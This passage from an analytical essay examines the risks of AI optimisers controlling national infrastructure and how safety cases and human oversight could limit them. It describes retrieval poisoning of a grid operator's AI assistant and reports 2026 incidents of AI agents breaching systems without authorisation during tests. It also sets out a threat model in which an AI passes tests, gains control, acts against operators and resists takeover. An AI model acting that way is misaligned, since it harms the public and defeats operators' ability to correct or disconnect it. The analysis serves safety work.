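Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no precise measure of either property. Critics also point to dangerous organisations, such as aircraft carriers, that have run for years with few serious accidents. AI could make complex interactions easier to foresee by simulating more of them, but it would add a component that is hard to understand. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that combining complex AI with an already complicated grid could lead to new kinds of failure.

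The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle showed in 1999 that optimisation alone can make a system fragile. In their theory of "highly optimized tolerance", a designer puts the limited protection available where shocks are most likely. This makes the system very robust against the shocks it was designed for but very fragile to others.

Suppose a country has 100 repair crews. A storm will hit either the west (90% likely) or the east (10% likely), and the damage will be £1,200 million divided by the number of crews in the half it hits. Average damage is lowest with 75 crews in the west and 25 in the east.

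| | Expected damage, 75 and 25 crews | Expected damage, 50 and 50 crews |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast is right | £19.2 million | £24 million |
| Probabilities are the other way round | £44.8 million | £24 million |

The optimised plan saves 20% if the forecast is right and costs 87% more if the forecast is backwards. An area with no storms forecast would get no crews. Iberia's emergency plans had a similar weakness because engineers had designed them for the wrong kind of shock.

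This does not count against optimisation in general, because a planner can include a wider range of storms in the program. It will then recommend splitting the crews evenly if both halves are equally likely to be hit. But someone has to think of the unfamiliar shock first, and pay for protection that looks wasteful in most years.

### Wrong models and wrong objectives

These weaknesses could lead to a national catastrophe through any of five causes: a wrong model, a wrong objective, an intruder, an AI with aims of its own, or a person or group who seizes the controls. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from the first failure to catastrophe needs its own evidence. Evidence that an AI makes a dangerous mistake, for example, does not show that the mistake would spread or that people could not recover from it.

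An optimiser with a wrong model overestimates what some equipment can do and relies heavily on that equipment, because the model makes it look cheap. For example, if a program estimates the limits of 100 identical lines with random errors, it will put the most load on the lines whose limits it has overestimated. An unusual event then exposes the errors in many places at once, and local protection fails to contain the damage.

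The evidence for the early steps is strong. In Texas, the owners' stated temperature limits were wrong, and in Spain the generators did not control voltage as the rules assumed. There is much less evidence that AI would make such errors more often than engineers do. The least convincing step is the failure of local protection, because relays and local controllers can be built to work from their own measurements, whatever the central model predicts.

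A wrong objective causes harm even when the model is accurate. Someone leaves a harm out of the formula, the optimiser finds a plan that scores well by causing that harm, and the good scores hide it. The people who notice the harm have no power to change the formula. A simple case occurred in Texas, where cutting a megawatt of supply to a gas plant counted the same as cutting a megawatt to an office. New York's fire-station models had a similar flaw.

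This route is more likely to lead to a harm that falls on a small group for years, like the repeated cuts in Dockside. A sudden national disaster is the least likely result, because when a whole country loses power, people quickly notice and complain, and politicians have strong reasons to step in.

### Intruders

An intruder has to get into the control system, learn enough about it to send harmful commands, avoid detection and then keep the operators from undoing the damage. Attackers have already done most of this on a smaller scale. In December 2015, hackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored the power by hand at the substations within several hours.

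Keeping the power off was therefore the hardest part of the attack in Ukraine. It would be much easier in a country that had dismissed its crews or installed equipment that did not work without central commands. A central optimiser would also be a more valuable target, since one break-in could reach all five networks. But a single well-funded security team may defend it better than dozens of small water companies can defend themselves.

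Attackers can also use AI as an indirect way in. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant looks up answers in manuals and incident reports. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks routine. A tired engineer approves it and never learns of the break-in. Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what such a system can access and do, and making its actions reversible.

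### An AI with aims of its own

In this route, an AI's behaviour consistently serves some result other than the one its operators assigned, whether or not it has anything like desires. The chain has five steps:

1. Training produces such a system.
2. It behaves well enough in tests to pass them.
3. Operators give it control of important equipment.
4. It acts against their instructions, and they notice too late.
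5. They cannot take back control.

Incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents sometimes access real systems without permission. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached the systems of three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly.

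These incidents are good evidence that an AI can exceed its authority while pursuing an ordinary task, without any hostility. They are much weaker evidence about how a grid controller would behave, because none of the agents ran a national network and the developers were testing their hacking ability, so attacks of some kind were part of the task.

Sienicki and Sienicki summarise the argument that having more resources, or staying switched on, can help a system achieve almost any aim. They add that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Steps 1 and 2 are plausible but uncertain, and researchers disagree about how likely they are. A central optimiser makes step 3 much easier, because its operators would grant the access that a rogue system would otherwise have to gain for itself. Step 5 is the most likely to fail as long as people can disconnect the AI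 and run the equipment without it.

### Whoever holds the controls

A central optimiser could also be misused while working as designed. A government, a faction within it or the company that supplies the software could take control, lawfully or not, and change the objective or the list of protected customers. It could then use power, water or travel to reward supporters and punish opponents. This could last only if staff obeyed and the victims had no alternative.

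Governments have shut down individual networks before. In January 2011, during mass protests, the Egyptian authorities ordered the country's internet providers to cut off service. Nearly all of them complied, and most of the country was offline for about five days. This happened without a central optimiser, so dividing a network among separate companies is a poor defence against a government that can give orders to all of them.

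Still, separate companies offer some protection. One Egyptian provider, Noor, stayed online for the first few days of the 2011 internet shutdown. When an order has to pass through many people, each of them can delay, refuse or leak it, and this is where a seizure of control is most likely to fail. An automatic system would remove many of those people. It could also be far more selective, for example by cutting off the homes of a few thousand organisers without their neighbours noticing.

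Better engineering helps least against misuse by a government, because a government may control the defences that an intruder or a faulty AI would have to defeat. Courts, elections and laws that limit what the system can do to any one household matter more, as do technical limits that no single office can remove.

### When separate controllers do worse

Fragmented control also kills people. In the 2003 Italian blackout, Swiss operators waited ten minutes after the first line failed before they telephoned their Italian counterparts, and the cut in imports they then requested was too small. A controller with authority on both sides of the border could have made a larger cut within a minute or so, and might well have prevented the blackout.

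A blackout the month before affected about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Alarm software had failed at an Ohio utility, so its operators did not realise they were losing transmission lines, and the regional coordinator lacked up-to-date data that would have revealed the danger. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that the blackout caused about 90 deaths in New York City alone.

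Separate controllers can also make conflicting decisions. A power company acting alone might cut power to the communication equipment it needs for its next command, much as Texas cut power to gas plants. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) describes a joint response for a power grid and the communications network that controls it. A program first identifies the unavoidable failures, then redistributes the remaining power so that communication equipment stays on and no line overloads. In many simulated scenarios, it saved nearly as much as the best possible response.

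These cases strongly support sharing data and acting jointly in an emergency, but they are weaker evidence for running every network from one place all the time. Italy needed someone who could see the Swiss lines and cut imports quickly, which did not require control of the railways or the waterworks. A central optimiser with wide powers could repeat the Ohio failure on a larger scale if its own alarms stopped working. RAND's study of the grid, which used simulated players, suggests that wide freedom of action also carries risks.

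### Too essential to switch off

All five routes become more dangerous if nobody can afford to turn the system off. In a hypothetical example, a central optimiser has a fault that costs the country £1 billion a year, and a replacement will take five years to build. Leaving the faulty system on until then would cost £5 billion. Switching it off in its first year would cost £2 billion, because experienced engineers can still run the networks separately. Ten years later, most of them have retired, companies have sold their backup equipment, and switching it off would cost £20 billion. A sensible government would then leave the system on, even though the fault is the same.

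Each decision to cut backup staff and equipment may have looked reasonable, because both cost money every year. The government also loses bargaining power, because a supplier that knows its customer cannot leave has less reason to fix faults or keep its prices down.

Dependence does not have to be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can delegate decisions and still have control, as long as they keep the authority and the practical means to replace the system. The failed restarts in Spain show that people cannot assume those means will work when needed. ENTSO-E's panel recommended realistic restart tests every three years. The equivalent for a central optimiser would be to switch it off regularly, one region at a time, and run the networks without it. Each exercise would cost money and perhaps cause some small outages, so it would be tempting to cancel.

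## What human operators add, and how a safety case would use them

A country can switch off a central optimiser only if it still has people who can run the networks without it. Most proposals also give people a part in daily operation, as approvers or supervisors. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People notice things that the model leaves out.
2. People can change the goal when pursuing it would do harm.
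3. People can answer for the outcome, which a program cannot.
4. People can run the networks when the program fails.

All four hold for some people some of the time. To count towards safety, they have to hold for the engineers on duty in an emergency, after years in which the program has rarely been wrong.

### The Ohio control room in 2003

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 is a good test of whether people notice what a machine misses, because investigators had transcripts of the operators' phone calls. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, describes how it began in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. The program that raised alarms stalled at 14:14. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate readings, but it had no alarm to signal that this program had failed, and the operators assumed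 from the lack of alarms that nothing was wrong.

| Time | Event | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line shared with a neighbouring company, AEP, disconnects and reconnects. | AEP phones at 14:32. The operator has no alarm and dismisses the report. |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one. | IT staff get an automatic page but do not tell the operators. |
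| 15:05 | A second line touches a tree and disconnects. | Nobody notices. |
| 15:32 | A third line does the same. | Nobody notices. |
| 15:36 to 15:46 | The operator of the Perry nuclear plant phones three times about voltage spikes. | Operators suspect a problem on someone else's system. |
| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP fails for good. | At 15:42 an operator tells IT staff that the computers are not updating. |
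| 16:05:57 | A fourth line overloads and disconnects. | Nobody can stop the cascade from here. |

The operators had almost two hours to act after the alarms failed, which is a long time on a power grid. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy had no system to do this automatically. Its operators had the authority to do it themselves, but they had never trained for an emergency on a simulator, and for most of the afternoon they did not realise that an emergency was under way.

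Other people did notice. AEP's staff saw the shared line disconnect at their end, the Perry operator saw his meters jump, and a tree-trimming crew saw a line touch a tree, though the crew added to the confusion by naming the wrong line. They all had their own instruments or saw events directly, whereas FirstEnergy's operators relied on the system that had failed. A second engineer looking at the same screens would probably have added little. People are much more useful as a check when they have a source of information that the program does not use.

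The case also supports more simple automation. A monitor that detected the alarm system's failure would have alerted the operators at 14:14, and a device that cut demand when the voltage fell might have stopped the cascade without their help.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Twenty years earlier, in *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working. She doubted that the operator would. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

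Checking the machine's decisions is harder still. Designers automate a decision because a computer can make it faster and take more into account. The supervisor therefore cannot check in real time that the computer has followed its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", which is a little too strong for a power grid, where an engineer with a simulator can often confirm that a plan keeps every line within its limits without knowing whether it is the cheapest. State Grid's Sichuan branch relies on much the same distinction when it has an independent system confirm core calculations.

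Automatic control can also hide a fault until it is serious. Suppose a water main starts to leak, and a controller keeps the pressure steady by running the pump harder. The pressure gauge reads normal while the pump goes from 60% to 100% of its power. Then the pressure collapses, and the engineer has to deal with a large leak instead of a small one. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should watch for unusual changes, such as the pump's rising power, and should make it obvious when they fail.

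Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. FirstEnergy's operators mostly made errors of omission.

Newer AI has not removed the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made their own identification before receiving AI advice. They then switched to a wrong answer at a rate of 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other.

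Those rates are fairly low, but the experiment tested only errors of commission. Omissions are likely to matter more in a control room, where the engineer may have no answer of her own to compare with the machine's. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how an AI focused on one task may leave out a hazard it would otherwise have reported, and how a person who trusts it will find the omission hard to notice.

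Making people decide before they see the AI's advice reduces over-reliance, although people trust and like such designs less, as *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but according to *Trusting the Tool* they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. An explanation such as "This switch will bring the Northfield line down to 85% of its limit" is useful, unlike "This plan has the highest expected value", because an engineer can test the predicted load in a simulator within seconds.

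*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues), from the European project AI4REALNET on grids, railways and air traffic, describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision aid in a transmission operator's control room. GridOptions gives engineers several options with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. The paper also cites a proposal for an AI assistant that warns operators in advance when its confidence in its next action is low. Both ideas give engineers something to consider before the last minute. However, an engineer can still choose confidently from a list that omits the best option, and the assistant can be wrong without warning when its confidence is high.

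### Whether a person improves the result

In experiments, a person and an AI working on the same decision do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found a gap of 0.23 standard deviations, though people with AI did better than people alone. When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations, but when the person was better alone, adding the AI raised it by 0.46.

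One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine. If so, engineers' approval will become less valuable as the program gets better than they are, unless they keep some knowledge that it lacks.

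Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers on generative AI, and found much the same pattern. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the human-AI combination performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the original analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which had hinted at improvement. The new result makes it harder to believe that the problem was going away by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so it probably contains some mistakes.

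Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The update cannot show that dividing the work caused this, but the finding suggests giving engineers their own job instead of asking them to repeat the program's work.

These averages leave out what each error costs, so they are weaker evidence against human approval in a control room than they look. Suppose a program makes 10,000 recommendations a year. Ten are dangerous, and carrying out any one of them would do £1 million of damage. An engineer rejects half of the dangerous ones but also mistakenly rejects 1% of the sound ones, and each mistaken rejection costs £10,000.

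| | Errors a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 10 | £10 million |
| With an engineer who catches 50% of dangerous advice | about 105 | about £6 million |
| With an engineer who catches 5% | about 109 | about £10.5 million |

An experiment that scored accuracy would find that the first engineer made results ten times worse, yet she saves £4 million. In general, if a fraction q of recommendations is dangerous, approval is worth having when

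q × c × H > (1 − q) × f × R,

where c is the share of dangerous advice the engineer catches, H the damage from each piece, f the share of sound advice she rejects and R the cost of rejecting it. Here the engineer has to catch at least 10%.

Nobody seems to know how often staff in a real control room catch dangerous AI recommendations, and automation bias lowers that rate most where such recommendations are rare. People may not do better in unfamiliar situations. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike those it had trained on. The study used three experimental tasks, so it is weak evidence about engineers with twenty years on one network. A network operator could measure the catch rate directly by inserting a few dangerous recommendations into simulator sessions.

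### Taking over by hand

Operators need practice to run the networks when the program fails, and automation gives them less of it. Bainbridge pointed out that a once-experienced operator may be inexperienced after years of monitoring. Novices adjusting an industrial process tend to make it swing back and forth around the target, while experts bring it there smoothly. The novice then cannot easily tell whether the fault or her own correction caused a swing.

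An operator who takes over needs an up-to-date picture of the system. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over during an emergency starts without that preparation, when the equipment is least likely to behave normally.

In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them manually, and that their successors would lack those skills. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, regular practice on a simulator. AI could improve simulators by generating a wider range of emergencies, but they still can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general strategies. Operators may need more training as the automatic system becomes more reliable, even though the expense becomes harder to justify.

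Human operators can respond to situations that their procedures do not cover, as the staff of the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant in Japan did in 2011. The tsunami of 11 March disabled the cooling pumps for three of the plant's four reactors. In little more than a day, about 200 workers laid some nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand to connect the pumps to parts of the site that still had power. They changed their plan when pressure began to rise fastest in a different reactor. All four reactors had reached safe shutdown by 15 March.

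Fukushima Daini is strong evidence that human judgement can limit a disaster, but it is one case, and people remember the successes. Skilled staff at Fukushima Daiichi, a few miles up the coast, could not prevent three meltdowns, largely because they had lost almost all their electricity. Daini had enough workers, they knew the site well, and they still had one power line. If a central optimiser let companies cut staff and spare equipment, its operators would be in a position closer to that of the staff at Daiichi.

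### Changing the goal and taking the blame

People can change a goal, but those with the authority to do so are often not the ones who see the need. A minister or regulator can revise a national objective over weeks or months. An engineer who learns that a hospital's generator has failed has to act within minutes. She needs a narrower power to add a limit, such as "keep this hospital connected", that the program must obey in every later plan. Even with that power, she might not use it. FirstEnergy's operators were allowed to disconnect some customers to keep supplying the rest, but they never tried.

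Whether people can answer for the outcome is more doubtful. The policy researcher Ben Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also found that the policies make algorithms look safe, which helps agencies adopt faulty ones, while vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. Even so, Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human oversight is becoming American policymakers' default answer to AI in government.

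Suppose a program sends an engineer 600 instructions an hour to approve, one every six seconds, and one of them cuts off a dialysis clinic. Her name is on the approval, but she had no realistic chance of catching the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Such oversight is worse than none, since it protects the company that set the pace from blame.

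The objection is convincing against nominal oversight, but not against every arrangement that includes a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for a fair arrangement. The system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. In the dialysis case, the engineer does not meet the second condition, but the executive who approved the design might.

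Investigators can also assign responsibility above the control room. In its final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American reliability body NERC blamed decisions by individuals and organisations rather than a failed alarm program or a tree. Those decisions included the failure to keep trees away from the lines. Green wants this kind of scrutiny before anything goes wrong. He proposes that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could proceed.

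### Matching people to the time available

Nobody can approve an action that has to happen within milliseconds. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe four ways to combine people with AI in infrastructure, and these fit the grid's time scales fairly well:

| When people decide | Role | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand, because the event lasts seconds or less | Out of the loop: engineers set the operating envelope and test it | Instant balancing, stopping a cascade of failures |
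| During operation, with minutes to intervene | On the loop: engineers watch and can override | Steady running, predicting when equipment needs repair |
| Before each action | In the loop: nothing happens without approval | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network |
| Throughout a crisis | In command: people set goals, limits and rules for escalation | Disasters, large cyberattacks |

Sharma and Pursiainen expect an infrastructure operator to use several of these at once and switch between them. They also concede that in a crisis, AI may fail when events go beyond its assumptions, while stressed people narrow their attention and make more mistakes.

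The weak point is the switch from being on the loop to being in command. An engineer may have to make that switch within hours, and FirstEnergy's operators did not know that they needed to. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she concluded, nobody should build the process.

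### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

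The Act does not ban fully automatic operation, as Sharma and Pursiainen note, and it does not require a person to approve every action. This is sensible, because a protection relay could not meet such a requirement. The EU has postponed these duties for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The Act would probably cover a central optimiser, because its definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A supplier might still argue that an optimiser is not a safety component, because infrastructure would need it to function. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but that it does not need in order to function.

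A larger weakness is that the law requires a way to stop the system safely but doesn't specify how to show that five linked networks would be safe afterwards. International standards are more detailed. One ISO document discusses using safety functions that contain no AI to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and another covers how control passes from a machine to a person.

### One unsafe command

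Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 software experiment with John Knight, later argued that safety is a problem of control. On her account, accidents happen when the people and machines in control fail to keep a system within its safety limits, often because they have a false picture of its state. Engineers traditionally looked for components that might break, but in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she drew attention to accidents in which every component did what its designers intended. A recent example is Spain in 2025, where emergency plans disconnected customers as designed while the voltage was already too high.

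Her method of hazard analysis, called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), looks for these failures before they happen. Suppose a central optimiser can order a waterworks to stop its pumps for 30 minutes to relieve an overloaded power line. The town's tank holds 600 cubic metres, and the town uses 200 an hour. The analysis goes like this:

1. Name the loss and the hazard. Here the loss is a town without water, and the hazard is a nearly empty tank.
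2. Draw the control structure, showing who can command what and which readings come back. The optimiser commands the pump controller, a gauge reports the water level, and an engineer can cancel the command.
3. Ask how the command could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, and write constraints to prevent it.

Step 3 considers four possibilities for every command:

| What goes wrong | Result |
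|---|---|
| The optimiser does not send the command. | The line disconnects, and the pumps may lose power anyway. |
| It sends the command when the tank is down to 80 cubic metres. | The tank is empty after 24 minutes. |
| It sends the command too late. | The line has already gone, and the town uses up stored water for nothing. |
| The stop lasts too long because the link fails before the restart command. | Even a full tank is empty after three hours. |

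A likely cause of the nearly empty tank is a gauge stuck at 500. The optimiser then makes the right decision on false data. An engineer with the same reading would approve it, just as FirstEnergy's operators trusted alarms that had gone silent. Two constraints on the pump controller would be better, because they don't depend on the AI being right or the engineer being awake. The controller could use a second gauge and block any command to stop the pumps when the tank holds less than 200 cubic metres. It could also restart the pumps after 30 minutes unless it receives a new command.

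STPA treats the engineer as another controller whose understanding of the system can be wrong, which makes it well suited to systems that mix people and AI. Analysts using it still find only the hazards they think of, and an optimiser for a whole country can combine commands in far more ways than anyone could list. For example, if the optimiser stops the pumps at 200 waterworks at once, each stop may be safe. But if the controllers all restart the pumps half an hour later, and each waterworks uses 2 megawatts, the grid has to supply an extra 400 megawatts at the same moment.

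### A sketch of the safety case

The top claim of a safety case for a level 4 system might be that the optimiser can control equipment in all five networks, within stated limits, without making a national failure more likely than it is now. At least five other claims would be needed to support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Can anyone support it yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Local protection blocks dangerous commands, whatever the optimiser does. | Hazard analysis, and tests that feed the worst possible commands to real equipment | For single devices and sites, yes. **For combinations across five networks, no.** |
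| The networks reach a safe state if the optimiser stops. | Unannounced disconnections, first in one region and then in several | Partly, for a power grid. **For five networks together, no.** |
| Staff can run the networks by hand. | Timed exercises with the people and equipment actually on duty | Today, yes, because they already do. **Nobody knows for how long after a handover.** |
| People can see, contest and change the objective. | Published weights, an appeals process, and a record of changes that followed complaints | Within one regulated sector, largely. **Across sectors, no.** |
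| The optimiser gains authority only in stages, after passing tests set in advance. | Results from each stage, checked by someone independent of the supplier | For the early stages, yes. **For national control, no.** |

Local protection is valuable when it fails independently of the optimiser. Suppose the optimiser sends a dangerous command once a year, and protection fails to block one in a thousand. A dangerous command then gets through about once in a thousand years. But if one dangerous command in ten results from a faulty gauge that the protection also relies on, one gets through about once a decade. The safety case therefore has to trace each protective device's sensors, software and power supply, and show that the optimiser cannot change the device's settings.

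The safe state is difficult because a network such as a power grid cannot halt like a train at a signal. It has to keep balancing supply and demand. A default that is safe for one device may also be dangerous when many devices adopt it together, as with the 200 waterworks whose pumps all restart at once. Staggering the restarts would solve that problem, but only testing on the real networks could reveal how many similar problems remain.

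Green's two stages could supply much of the evidence that people can contest the system's objective, because the weights and the plan for human oversight would be put before the public in advance. A regulator would also have to show that complaints sometimes lead to changes.

Most operators would first run the program in shadow, with no control over the system, then let it advise, then let it act with human approval. Letting it act without approval is harder to justify, because it takes a very long record to show that national failures are rare. If they happen at random at a rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. To be 95% confident that failures happen less than once a century, an operator would need about 300 years without one. Ten regions could provide that record in 30 years, but only if they failed independently and regional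 failures were a complete guide to national ones. A supplier that replaced its model every six months would restart the count each time, unless it could show that the old record still applied.

A good operating record will therefore never be enough by itself to justify national control, and most of the case has to rest on protection, disconnection tests and manual operation. People's behaviour also needs retesting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of Kentucky judges who at first adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their old habits. Engineers may likewise drift towards approving everything, so a catch rate measured in the first year is weak evidence of the rate in the tenth. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest tracking whether the gap is widening between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to monitor and interrupt them.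 They admit that neither has an agreed measure, but the results of repeated exercises would be a rough substitute for a measure of society's capacity.

Leveson is sceptical of safety cases because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. The British air force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A national optimiser would need a second team, with its own budget, to try to refute its safety case.

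The regulator could also make the optimiser's authority temporary. A permit for automatic control across sectors might last a year and lapse in any region that had not completed its disconnection exercise. An operator that cancelled an exercise to save money would then lose the use of the optimiser in that region.
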